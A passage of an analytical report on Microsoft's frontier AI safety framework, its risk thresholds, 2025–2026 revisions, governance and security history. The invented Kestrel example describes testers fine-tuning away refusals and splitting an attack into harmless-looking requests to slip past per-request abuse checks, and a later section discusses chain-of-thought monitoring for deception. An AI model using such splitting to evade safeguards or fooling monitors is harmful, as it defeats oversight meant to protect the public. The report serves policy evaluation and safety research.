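| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new weapon, or makes a known one significantly easier for a low-skilled person | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to attack hardened targets in new ways | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost, greatly speeding it up |

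Models rated low or medium need only follow the ordinary rules of the Responsible AI programme. Models rated high or critical need further review and safeguards before release.

The weapons ratings depend on both the attacker's skill and the weapon's novelty. Helping a science graduate with a known weapon counts as much as helping an expert with a new one. This makes sense because lowering the skill required increases the number of possible attackers, and a new weapon may get past defences designed for older ones.

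Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation. It says it is still researching how to test for these risks before release and what level of risk to accept. A model therefore can't receive a rating for either, and the later steps in the framework, which all depend on ratings, can't be applied to them. For manipulation, Microsoft relies instead on a rule that forbids customers to use its AI services to manipulate people.

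Other developers have the same gap. Stelling and colleagues found safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, with companies typically describing research plans instead. But Microsoft's December 2026 policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* cites loss-of-control incidents from the previous six months as evidence that "once-hypothetical risks are now concrete".

### Safeguards and the decision to release

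Security comes first, because anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can run it without Microsoft's protections. Every model that goes through the first screen gets basic security. If Microsoft rates a model high in any risk category, it must protect the weights against insiders and most cybercrime groups. Microsoft encrypts the weights, limits who can access them, and has security testers try to steal them.

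That standard does not cover hackers working for hostile governments, who might have the strongest interest in stealing a model that helps with weapons. Microsoft calls for the highest level of security for critical models, but admits that the necessary methods need more work. It expects those methods to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network.

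The safety measures are more familiar. Microsoft can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use for abuse, document its limits and prohibited uses, and offer it to a small group of trusted users first. It then rates the model again with these protections in place, and every rating must be low or medium.

If Microsoft finds "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", it promises to pause both development and deployment until its safeguards are sufficient. This is firmer than the 2022 Standard's rule on missed targets and compares well with other frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, whereas Microsoft uses "will". However, Microsoft decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient.

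Executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or people they delegate, make the final decision. The recommendation they receive must argue that:

- safeguards have brought the model's risk down to low or medium
- the model's marginal benefits outweigh any remaining risk
- the safeguards and documentation will allow Microsoft to release it securely

The executives must also check that staff made an honest attempt to find everything the model can do. Microsoft then publishes the model's risk classification and information about its abilities, limits and tests, leaving out details that could help an attacker or reveal commercial secrets.

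### An invented model, from first screen to release

Suppose Microsoft trains Kestrel, a hypothetical general-purpose model, with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs. Kestrel is large enough for the frontier-model laws to apply, so Microsoft screens it. Midway through pre-training, its scores for spatial understanding are ordinary, but it is far ahead of earlier models in software engineering and tool use. The same pattern appears after post-training, and Microsoft orders a deeper assessment.

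One scenario in the cyber risk model involves a small criminal gang trying to shut down a water company. Its members can write simple programs, but their bottleneck is finding unknown flaws in industrial software. The testers fine-tune Kestrel to stop refusing requests and give it a simulated water plant, suitable tools and as much computing power as a gang could afford. Programmers of modest skill working with Kestrel find several unknown flaws, combine them and take over the plant, while those using the best open-weight model fail.

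The result fits the high level, for which Microsoft gives new chains of unknown flaws as an example. It might also fit the critical level, which includes helping a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities. The testers repeat the experiment with beginners, who make no progress, so they choose the high rating. They rate Kestrel low on weapons and medium on autonomy.

Microsoft restricts access to the weights and hires a security firm to try to steal them. Developers train Kestrel to refuse requests for help with attacks, and add software that checks each request for signs of abuse. But when the testers try again, they still take over the plant by dividing the work into small requests that look harmless. Kestrel is still rated high, so Microsoft can't release it.

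The developers then build a monitor that analyses a customer's requests together. This time the testers get only minor help, and the rating drops to medium. If no safeguard had worked, Microsoft would have had to stop developing Kestrel as well as keep it off the market.

The staff recommend a limited release to companies that defend computer networks. They argue that these companies will find and repair many flaws before criminals discover them, and that this benefit outweighs the remaining risk. The executives agree. Six months later, Microsoft runs the first screen again. If it later wants to let customers fine-tune Kestrel, it must repeat the deeper assessment, because customers might train away the refusals.

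### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The thresholds for weapons, cyber and autonomy are the same in both versions. Much of the machinery around them changed, as a comparison of the 2026 text with the one Microsoft published in 2025 shows:

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyber and autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without thresholds |
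| Models screened | Models that Microsoft is optimising for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs | Models covered by frontier-model laws, and models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned |
| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | A significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond it in most of them | No definition, although the term still triggers the deeper assessment |
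| First screen | During and after pre-training, before release, then at least every six months | Adds a screen after post-training |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When a deployed model's risk profile materially changes |
| Risk modelling | Mentioned only in passing | Described for each capability |
| Outside evaluators | "As appropriate" | Independent internal experts decide whether to involve them |
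| Monitoring in use | Can include automated monitoring of chain-of-thought outputs | Drops that reference and adds detail on responding to incidents |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every 12 months |
| Publishing revisions | Where appropriate | Within 30 days for material revisions |

The change in scope may extend screening to some models that were too small for Microsoft's old trigger, if Microsoft offers them in Europe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of the old trigger. But the change also drops a 2025 rule that required Microsoft to screen any model it expected to be unusually capable, whatever its size. Without that rule, an efficiently trained model might match the capabilities of much larger ones without being screened.

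Another disadvantage of relying on the law is that the framework will cover fewer models if legislators raise their limits or repeal a statute, even if Microsoft leaves the text unchanged. But it is harder for the company to reinterpret a legal definition in its favour than to adjust its own expectations about a model. In the change log, Microsoft states only that the new scope matches that of the regulations.

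The longer gap between deeper assessments is easier to defend, because elicitation takes considerable resources and repeating it on an unchanged model may reveal little. Microsoft says it made the change to match emerging industry standards. But Stelling and colleagues point out that new tools and attack methods can make old safeguards inadequate even when the model stays the same. A new attack method might count as a material change, but the framework's examples concern fine-tuning. The six-monthly screen continues, though general benchmarks would be unlikely to reveal that users had found a way around a model's refusals.

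Chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Software that reads it may catch a model planning to deceive its user or helping with an attack. In 2025 Microsoft promised to use such monitoring only "as appropriate", so deleting the reference removed no firm obligation, and the company may still monitor chain of thought. Even so, it is odd that the revision deletes one of the few concrete methods for detecting deception while adding loss of control to the list. The change log does not mention the deletion, unless it belongs under "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". The missing definition of frontier capabilities is also unexplained.

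In its transparency report, Microsoft says the 2026 changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and mainly make its practices clearer to outsiders. This could be true of its day-to-day work. Staff may still assess models every six months, or Microsoft may have had no model that needed a second assessment. The added descriptions of risk modelling and internal reporting may record what employees already did.

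The statement is wrong as a description of Microsoft's written promises. Customers and regulators could have held the company to a new deeper assessment every six months under the old text, and they can't under the new one. The statement also doesn't fit easily with another passage in the same report, where Microsoft presents adding loss of control to the list as an improvement in its readiness for new risks. Either the addition changed how staff work, in which case operational policy did shift, or the longer list is so far mostly a statement of intent.

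Microsoft publishes a change log with reasons for most of the important changes to its framework. Stelling and colleagues argue that without such records outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. Readers of Microsoft's log can see that the company strengthened its promises on outside testing and publication while loosening its schedule.

### Do general benchmarks warn of danger?

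Microsoft argues that general benchmarks are currently the most useful early sign of dangerous abilities. They take few enough resources to run repeatedly, and they let the company concentrate its specialists on a few models. Many of its other models are built for speed or low cost and are unlikely to have such abilities. Microsoft plans to test more directly for the tracked capabilities as better methods become available.

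The argument works best for large general-purpose models, whose abilities tend to improve together. If a model can't plan a long task or write good software, it is unlikely to help much with a sophisticated cyberattack. The argument is weaker for specialised models. A model trained mainly on biological data might do badly at spatial puzzles and software engineering but still give a weapons developer real help. Microsoft could miss such a model, especially if it is also too small to be covered by the frontier-model laws.

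More direct screens already exist. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft helped to found, describes comparing a new model with one that developers have already evaluated. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, its biological risk is probably lower too. Microsoft has added tests of biology research ability and hazardous content to its internal benchmarking system. However, Microsoft had already promised a more direct screen in its 2025 framework, and a year later it had added only the names of the two new capabilities to that passage.

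The 70 percent rule is useful because a benchmark no longer shows which model is more capable once every leading model gets nearly full marks. But AI models improve quickly, so Microsoft has to keep replacing its tests. This makes scores hard to compare from year to year, and there is no fixed point at which a model becomes capable enough to worry about.

The 2025 definition of frontier capabilities had a similar weakness. It covered only models that went beyond the existing frontier, so a model that matched a dangerous rival model could have gone without closer study. Removing the definition fixed this but left outsiders unable to tell which results Microsoft would treat as a warning.

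### Thresholds without numbers

All the ratings depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which means a real increase in what a person can do. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible across models and situations, while the science of measuring these risks is still young. This reasoning has some merit, because a precise cutoff on a poor test would give false confidence, and developers might learn to train models that stay just below it.

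The disadvantage is that two honest assessors could give the same model different ratings. If beginners succeed at a dangerous task 15 percent of the time with an AI model and 10 percent without it, one assessor might call the difference meaningful and the other might not. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), developers often do not explain in their frameworks why they chose their thresholds or how they translate test results into severity and likelihood. Microsoft explains neither in its framework.

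The problem is common to the whole industry. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. The assessment covered the first version of Microsoft's framework, and it measured what companies wrote down, not what they did. The comparison with nuclear power is also demanding for such a young field. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 percent, so part of the gap results from companies' choices.

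Safeguards can lower a model's weapons rating, because a model that refuses to help counts as low, but they might not lower its autonomy rating. Autonomy ratings describe how much work a model can do, and the high level includes doing the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. Refusals and account monitoring don't change that ability. Read literally, the framework would require Microsoft to make such a model less capable before selling it. Assessors might count outside controls, such as limits on what the model can access, as lowering the rating. Microsoft needs to clarify this, because it is likely to relax or abandon a rule that seems to forbid a profitable and widely available kind of product.

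### Marginal risk and marginal benefits

The framework uses the word "marginal" for two comparisons. During the deeper assessment, staff ask how much danger a model adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere. Before release, executives ask whether the model's added benefits outweigh the risk that remains after safeguards.

Microsoft links the comparison of risks to its aim of keeping safeguards proportionate. If anyone can already download an equally helpful model, withholding Microsoft's version protects few people. But the baseline rises with each generation of models. Suppose an amateur's chance of carrying out an attack is 1 in 1,000, and each new generation adds another 1 in 1,000. A developer that compares each model only with the previous generation will find a small increase every time, even though the chance will have risen to 11 in 1,000 after ten generations.

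The Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls this "risk creep" in a report that Microsoft cites in its framework. It adds that a fixed baseline could leave a cautious developer behind while less careful competitors carry on. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could lower their standards together if each measures its risk against the others. Microsoft mentions open-weight models, which is more defensible than comparing itself with rivals' restricted services, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But Microsoft doesn't set a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk.

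The benefits test applies in addition to the requirement for a low or medium risk rating, so on paper Microsoft can't use a model's benefits to excuse a high risk. The test could even lead executives to reject a medium-risk model that has little value.

But Microsoft doesn't define a benefit or explain how to weigh it against a small chance of disaster. It defends the whole framework as proportionate but gives no separate reason for this test. The probability of a rare attack is much harder to estimate than revenue or a product's convenience. Microsoft and its customers would also receive most of the benefits, while strangers would bear much of the risk. A fair comparison would need someone to represent those strangers when the decision is made.

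### Who makes the decision

Under the framework, Microsoft executives receive the evidence from their own staff and decide whether to release a model. Outside experts may take part in the tests, but no one outside the company has a vote on the release. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the framework, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 25 percent for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, because the first version of the framework mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. The median score was zero. Like the 2025 version, the 2026 version has the Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, review changes to the framework, but it doesn't give her a veto over a model.

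Governments have some access through Microsoft's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), two government bodies that study advanced models. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on testing high-risk abilities and the safeguards meant to contain them. The framework does not list either agreement as a condition of release.

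In its December 2026 policy paper, Microsoft argues for a stricter system than its own. It wants independent assessments in addition to companies' own tests and, for the most advanced models, compulsory government testing before release. It also says some abilities could become too consequential for private companies to control alone. Under the framework, Microsoft's executives can still approve a model that no government has tested.

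## The case that early process grows into capacity for catastrophic risk

Microsoft's framework leaves much to the judgement of staff and executives. One reason to trust that judgement is that Microsoft has years of practice at similar decisions. The leaders of its Responsible AI programme have made versions of this argument since 2023.

### What Microsoft's leaders say

Brad Smith made an early version of this argument in his foreword to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023). He wrote that the company "didn't start from scratch" on AI governance because it could borrow from its work on cybersecurity, privacy and digital safety. He added that some of the most important lessons had come from reviewing individual sensitive cases. Microsoft had completed roughly 600 of these reviews by then. On this view, each review sets a precedent and gives a few more employees experience with the process.

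Natasha Crampton wrote in a 2023 post for Microsoft that people often asked her how well placed the company was "to meet this moment". In answer, she pointed to the personal involvement of top executives, the senior leaders responsible for AI governance in each core business group, and the company's investment in staff. Eric Horvitz's account of Aether also describes how hard cases reached those executives.

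In *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Hutson and Crampton (2025) wrote that Microsoft's early spending on the programme had "positioned us well" to prepare for new AI regulation. A year later, Microsoft returned to Crampton's earlier phrase and said its experience was "helping us meet this moment".

These statements are about AI governance in general or about complying with the law. Smith came closest to discussing catastrophic risk in *Governing AI*, where he wrote that the 2018 accountability principle meant keeping AI under human control. He proposed compulsory "safety brakes" for AI systems that run critical infrastructure such as power grids, and licences for highly capable models. Both proposals depended on new laws, but Smith made them a year before the Seoul commitments, so at least one leader of the older programme was already thinking about large-scale dangers.

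Applied to catastrophic risk, the full argument would run like this:

1. Since 2016 or 2017 Microsoft has built up trained staff, a record of decided cases, ways to pass hard questions upwards, and executives who are used to answering them.
2. A company needs years to build these things and can't assemble them in a crisis.
3. Managing catastrophic risk requires many of the same things.
4. Microsoft keeps them in working order, and lets them prevail when they conflict with commercial goals.
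5. Therefore, Microsoft was better prepared for catastrophic risk in 2025 than it would have been without the older programme.

The first, second and fourth premises are empirical. The third is partly empirical, but it also depends on what one thinks the job involves. Someone who sees it mainly as organising reviews and making decisions will find more overlap than someone who sees it mainly as biology and computer science. Smith and Crampton do not state the fourth premise, but without it the argument shows only that Microsoft has the means to act.

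The conclusion is also modest, because Microsoft could be better prepared than it would have been without the programme and still be badly underprepared.

### Absorptive capacity

Management research offers some support for the idea that this kind of capacity takes years to build. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

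In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. For an organisation to learn, knowledge must also spread between departments, and employees must know who can help with which problem. Microsoft's network of Responsible AI Champions seems well suited to this.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm can't quickly buy all of this by hiring people or acquiring another company. New technical staff take a long time to become fully useful because much of what they need to know about the firm's routines is unwritten. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may even lose the ability to see which developments matter, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout".

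Suppose Microsoft hired a virologist in 2025 to test whether its models could help make a weapon. The virologist would have joined a company that already had reviewers, a team experienced in attacking its own products, and a way to report worrying results to senior executives. A company without these would have had to set them up during testing.

The theory also predicts that the older programme would help least with unfamiliar subjects. Absorptive capacity is specific to a field, and people find it harder to learn about subjects far from what they know. Experience reviewing loan-screening tools, for example, teaches people very little about virology. The theory therefore predicts that Microsoft adapted fastest on cyberattacks, where it has decades of experience, and more slowly on biological weapons and loss of control. The framework has no thresholds for loss of control, which fits this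 prediction, although other developers have the same gap.

Firms also gain absorptive capacity by doing their own research. The theory therefore predicts an advantage for companies with a long history of AI governance, but also for companies that spent those years training frontier models. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI held it back from training such models during that time.

Cohen and Levinthal mention a further danger, the "competency trap", in which a firm gets acceptable results from an inferior method, keeps practising it, and never gains enough experience with a better one to see its advantages. The 2022 Standard's practice of negotiating a plan after a missed safety target could become such a trap if staff carried it over to a model that helps people make weapons.

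Absorptive capacity is also a theory of commercial innovation, in which a firm learns because it expects to profit. But safety staff sometimes learn that the firm should not sell its product. The theory may explain how quickly Microsoft could understand such a warning, but it gives no reason to expect the company to act on it.

### Can present-day harms add up to a catastrophe?

The older programme would need less adapting if present-day harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that they could. The paper is about human extinction or a decline from which civilisation can't recover, a more severe outcome than mass casualties.

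Most writing on catastrophic AI risk assumes what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a very advanced AI system causes a sudden disaster. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Microsoft's older responsible AI programme deals with many of them.

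Suppose AI-generated falsehoods persuade millions of people to ignore their health authorities, while automated fraud makes them afraid to bank online. Neither would destroy a country. But if a severe pandemic then arrived, many people would disbelieve official warnings, and the government would struggle to get money to those who had to stay at home.

Kasirzadeh believes this view can reconcile two groups who often treat their concerns as separate. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, told CNN in 2023 that his worries about existential risk "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, a Microsoft employee who makes a product harder to use for fraud also slightly reduces the risk of catastrophe.

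The hypothesis is plausible, but it rests on systems analysis and imagined scenarios, so it is hard to say how likely such a collapse is. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to quantify the thresholds at which accumulated harm would become critical. The harm would build up across many companies and countries, but Microsoft's reviewers mostly examine one product at a time, so each product could pass review while the total harm kept growing.

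More importantly, the framework's best-developed thresholds are for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as a biological attack. Reducing fraud may make society better able to cope with such an attack, but Microsoft can't learn from it whether its next model could help someone carry one out. The accumulative view gives good reason to value the older programme for its own sake, but less reason to think it prepared Microsoft for the newer work.

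### The Security Development Lifecycle

Smith and Crampton both cite security as a model for Microsoft's AI governance, so the company's security record is a fair test of how its processes mature. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, emailed all employees about what he called Trustworthy Computing and wrote that when new features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security".

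Microsoft began with "security pushes", short periods in which product teams concentrated on training, code reviews and testing. It then made these activities a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, which became mandatory company policy in 2004, according to Microsoft's *Security in Vista one step ahead*. A year later Michael Howard, one of the process's designers, told the trade publication eWeek that the policy covered about 90 percent of the products Microsoft shipped.

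Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, set out what a product team had to do:

| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Get an adviser from the central security team and agree on security goals |
| Design | Work out what attackers might want and how they could get it; switch off features most users don't need |
| Implementation | Follow secure coding standards, review the code, and use automated tools to find flaws |
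| Verification | Hold a security push on the nearly finished product, including its old code |
| Release | Pass through a Final Security Review by the central security team |
| Support | Fix newly discovered flaws and find out why the process missed them |

Engineers working on these products also had to take security training every year. The final review took place two to six months before a product was finished. It was meant to show the team and top management how well the product was likely to withstand attack, and was "not simply a pass/fail exercise".

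The early results were good. Lipner and Howard report that Windows Server 2003, the first operating system to go through most of the process, had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities than its predecessor. In two years its web server needed only one security bulletin, for a component that was off by default. Microsoft later said that Windows Vista was on course to have about 50 percent fewer vulnerabilities than the updated version of Windows XP that preceded it, even though Vista contained more code.

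The process probably did make the software safer, although these are Microsoft's own before-and-after comparisons and can't separate its effect from that of other changes, such as better programming tools. The number of known flaws also depends partly on how hard people look for them, and Lipner and Howard themselves called it "premature" to make conclusive claims. But they describe the same trend in the company's database and email software, and outsiders discovered many of the flaws, so the counts don't rely only on Microsoft's own testing.

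It also had feedback that work on catastrophic risk lacks. Microsoft learned from every newly reported flaw where the process had failed, and engineers could change their tools or training in response.

Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling, the design-stage study of possible attacks, the most valuable part of the process. They valued penetration testing, which means trying to break into a finished product, less highly. If those tests found many flaws, the earlier work had failed. The frontier framework's risk models are its equivalent of threat modelling, but it depends much more on late testing, because nobody can remove a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights and correcting them like a line of code.

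### The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings

In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's email service and read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most thorough outside account of what went wrong. The Board brought together government officials and private experts to investigate major cyberattacks for the US government.

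The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. They could use it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. It also stopped replacing such keys by hand that year, after a large cloud outage, and had no automatic system to take over. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government and business accounts too.

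State Department staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert they had written that used activity logs available only with a more expensive licence. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had rebuilt its identity system after a hacking campaign in 2009 that industry experts link to the same group. The Board also cited a separate intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, in which hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service gained access to Microsoft employees' email and some of the company's source code.

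The Board quoted Gates's memo at length and found that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It identified a series of decisions that together pointed to a culture of giving low priority to security investment and rigorous risk management.

This is a serious problem for the maturation argument. By 2023 Microsoft had more than 20 years of practice in security, with mandatory training and a central team of experts. If prior knowledge were enough, the company should have been among the first to fix its signing keys. Its competitors had acted on what they learned from the same earlier attacks.

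Microsoft's defenders could reply that the Lifecycle was a process for writing software, whereas many of the failures came from running a cloud service. Its main requirements in 2005 did not include replacing old keys, keeping logs or checking the laptops of newly acquired companies. This defence is reasonable, though it doesn't fully excuse the flaw that let a consumer key open government email. But it weakens the case for Microsoft's AI programme, because the company is now making a similar change, from reviewing products to controlling the models underneath them. The security precedent suggests that a process can work well for the products it was designed for and still leave gaps when the business changes.

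The Board also criticised how Microsoft explained the intrusion. In September 2023 the company published a post giving a likely account of how the hackers had obtained the key, but soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of that account. Microsoft acknowledged the error to the Board in November but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions. It had told the Board that the errors were "not material". This is a reason to want outside confirmation of the strength of Microsoft's AI programme, since much of the evidence for it also comes from the company's own reports.

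### Microsoft's response since 2023

Microsoft announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the Board was still investigating. The Board recommended that the chief executive and directors oversee the reforms directly, publish a plan with dates and hold senior managers accountable. It also suggested that Microsoft consider giving lower priority to new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

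Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work on its Secure Future Initiative at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*. But an article on the technology site Thurrott, *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, pointed out that the company had halted development of its main software platforms after the 2002 memo and had not done so this time. The article still said Microsoft seemed sincere about improving.

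By July 2026 Microsoft could report some nearly complete changes. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives these figures among others:

- Login protection that resists phishing covers 99.97 percent of combinations of user and device inside the company.
- Microsoft has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources.
- It has shut down 1.4 million unused apps.

The company also has deputy security chiefs and a central register of risks, which address the Board's complaint about governance more directly.

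The programme is unfinished. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and twelve as having made significant progress. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) gives a total of 28 objectives in April 2025. If the total has not changed, ten objectives were in none of these groups more than two and a half years after the programme began.

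Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, reported in September that Microsoft's leaders say they are seeing results. The published figures are mostly counts of installed protections, which are useful but don't establish that intrusions have become rarer or less damaging. It is too early to say whether the culture has changed permanently, since the decline after 2002 also took years to become visible.

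The scale of the response supports part of the maturation argument. A company without experienced security engineers and central teams could hardly have organised so much work so quickly. But in both 2002 and 2023 Microsoft made its largest efforts after its products' weaknesses had become a public embarrassment. With catastrophic risk, it would have to give safety the same priority before anything had gone wrong.

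## The case that it does not, and the case for waiting

There are three main reasons to doubt that the older programme prepared Microsoft for catastrophic risk. Its reviews assess how a model will be used rather than what it can do, reviewers learn little about rare disasters from small harms, and procedures can end up being followed for show. Some might also argue that Microsoft did not need to start early, because heavy safety processes should wait until models are capable enough to warrant them. Most outside research on these points covers the technology industry in general, not Microsoft.

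### Judging uses and judging abilities

Microsoft's submission to the Hiroshima reporting scheme lists restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses, all defined by what someone does with a product. The frontier framework instead rates what a model can do, a difference that matters most before the model is put to use.

Suppose Microsoft has just finished pre-training a general-purpose model that has no product or customers yet. A researcher then discovers that it could help a biology graduate design a dangerous pathogen. The Sensitive Uses criteria on Eric Horvitz's website apply to proposed products and services, which staff must send for review "before deployment". They would work like this:

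| Trigger | Does the model meet it? | When would the review start? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status or life opportunities | No, because it decides nothing about anyone's credit, job or immigration status | Only if someone later proposed such a use, and the reviewers would then be studying a different problem |
| Significant physical or psychological injury | Yes, through misuse, if the reviewers think misuse is likely enough | When someone proposes a product |
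| Human rights | Arguably, because the listed rights include life and security of the person | When someone proposes a product |

The injury trigger fits best, but its older wording referred to a "significant probability" of harm, so the model might still go unreviewed. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone would use the model to start an outbreak that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, yet few reviewers would call the probability significant.

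The timing of the Sensitive Uses review is harder to fix. Before anyone proposes a product, a thief could steal the model's weights, or Microsoft's staff could start using the model for their own research. The frontier framework's first screen would already have taken place, partway through pre-training. An employee could report the model to the Sensitive Uses team early, but only by treating an unfinished model as a proposed product.

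The older review has one advantage over the framework, which might miss the small biological model. That model would meet the review's injury trigger as soon as someone proposed to release it.

Defenders of the older programme can also reply that it did more than apply these triggers. Aether runs Laser studies, in which experts from across the company spend weeks or months examining a new technology. According to Horvitz's website, they examined the capabilities of pre-release versions of GPT-4 and of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, reported to senior executives, and advised the product teams months before general release.

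This study is the best evidence that Microsoft was already looking at models as well as uses. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the study took place more than a year before the Seoul commitments. But OpenAI controlled the training, so Microsoft's experts gained practice in studying a model but not in deciding whether to stop training one. Horvitz doesn't mention tests for weapons or cyberattacks in his account.

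Microsoft also has an Emerging Technologies programme, which studies new capabilities, such as memory and operating a computer, before the company has formal rules for them. It started in 2025, the same year as the framework, so it adds little to the head start.

### Learning from rare disasters

People who review ordinary products soon learn of their mistakes from complaints. A reviewer who wrongly approves a model that could help with a biological attack may hear nothing for years, so the absence of complaints doesn't show that the decision was right.

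A long record without a disaster is weaker evidence than it seems. Microsoft had received more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions by mid-2026. If each had carried the same independent risk of catastrophe and none had occurred, that record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 1 in 630 per case. By the same calculation, ten frontier models released without a disaster would rule out only risks above about 26 percent per model. Most of the 1,900 projects also had no chance of causing a catastrophe, so their record is even weaker evidence about models that might.

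Research on hazardous industries suggests that a clean record can make people less careful. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of Challenger, the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but those shuttles returned safely, and NASA's engineers and managers came to accept the damage. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance". Even though NASA's staff had developed and applied their risk procedures responsibly, over time the procedures themselves made the shuttle more vulnerable.

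Precedent could cause similar risk creep with frontier models. If assessors decide that a model's slight help with a weapon is not "meaningful" and nothing bad happens, they may rely on that decision to approve one that helps slightly more. Years of Sensitive Uses reviews might make this mistake more likely.

Metcalf and colleagues add that NASA had at least defined the losses it would not tolerate, while technology companies had set no such limit. This criticism is now partly out of date, since Microsoft has promised not to release a model that it still rates as high or critical risk after applying safeguards.

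Other industries also have better ways of learning from one another's accidents. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) observe in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that safety-critical industries have structured incident reviews, while AI developers have no robust equivalent. The Cyber Safety Review Board conducted such a review of Microsoft, but it covered the company's security.

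One reply is that a developer can learn without waiting for a disaster. It can test whether amateurs can complete a dangerous task with a model's help and get a result straight away. It can also learn from smaller incidents. In 2025 Microsoft wrote response plans for 13 kinds of AI incident and handled more than 11,000 submissions to its Security Response Center. It says it uses the lessons to improve its policies and safeguards.

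This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, because large attacks often use the same techniques as small ones. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, where there are few small incidents to study. Ordinary incidents can teach employees whom to call and how to withdraw a product quickly, but not how much pandemic risk to accept.

No other developer has had experience with AI catastrophes either. The lack of feedback limited what Microsoft could learn from its older reviews, but that doesn't mean the company would have been better prepared without them.

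### When process becomes display

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does or achieves. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who developed the idea in the 1970s, argued that organisations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate to outsiders, while daily work carries on much as before. For example, a head teacher might announce a new teaching policy but rarely visit classrooms to check whether anyone follows it.

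*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) describes another kind of gap, in which employees follow a policy faithfully but it doesn't achieve its purpose. According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), Bromley and Powell expect this more often where results are hard to measure. Preventing a catastrophe is an extreme case, because success means a rare event doesn't happen. Microsoft's assessors could complete every step in the framework and still miss a dangerous ability because they chose the wrong benchmarks. An auditor who checks whether staff follow the procedures would probably not notice the mistake.

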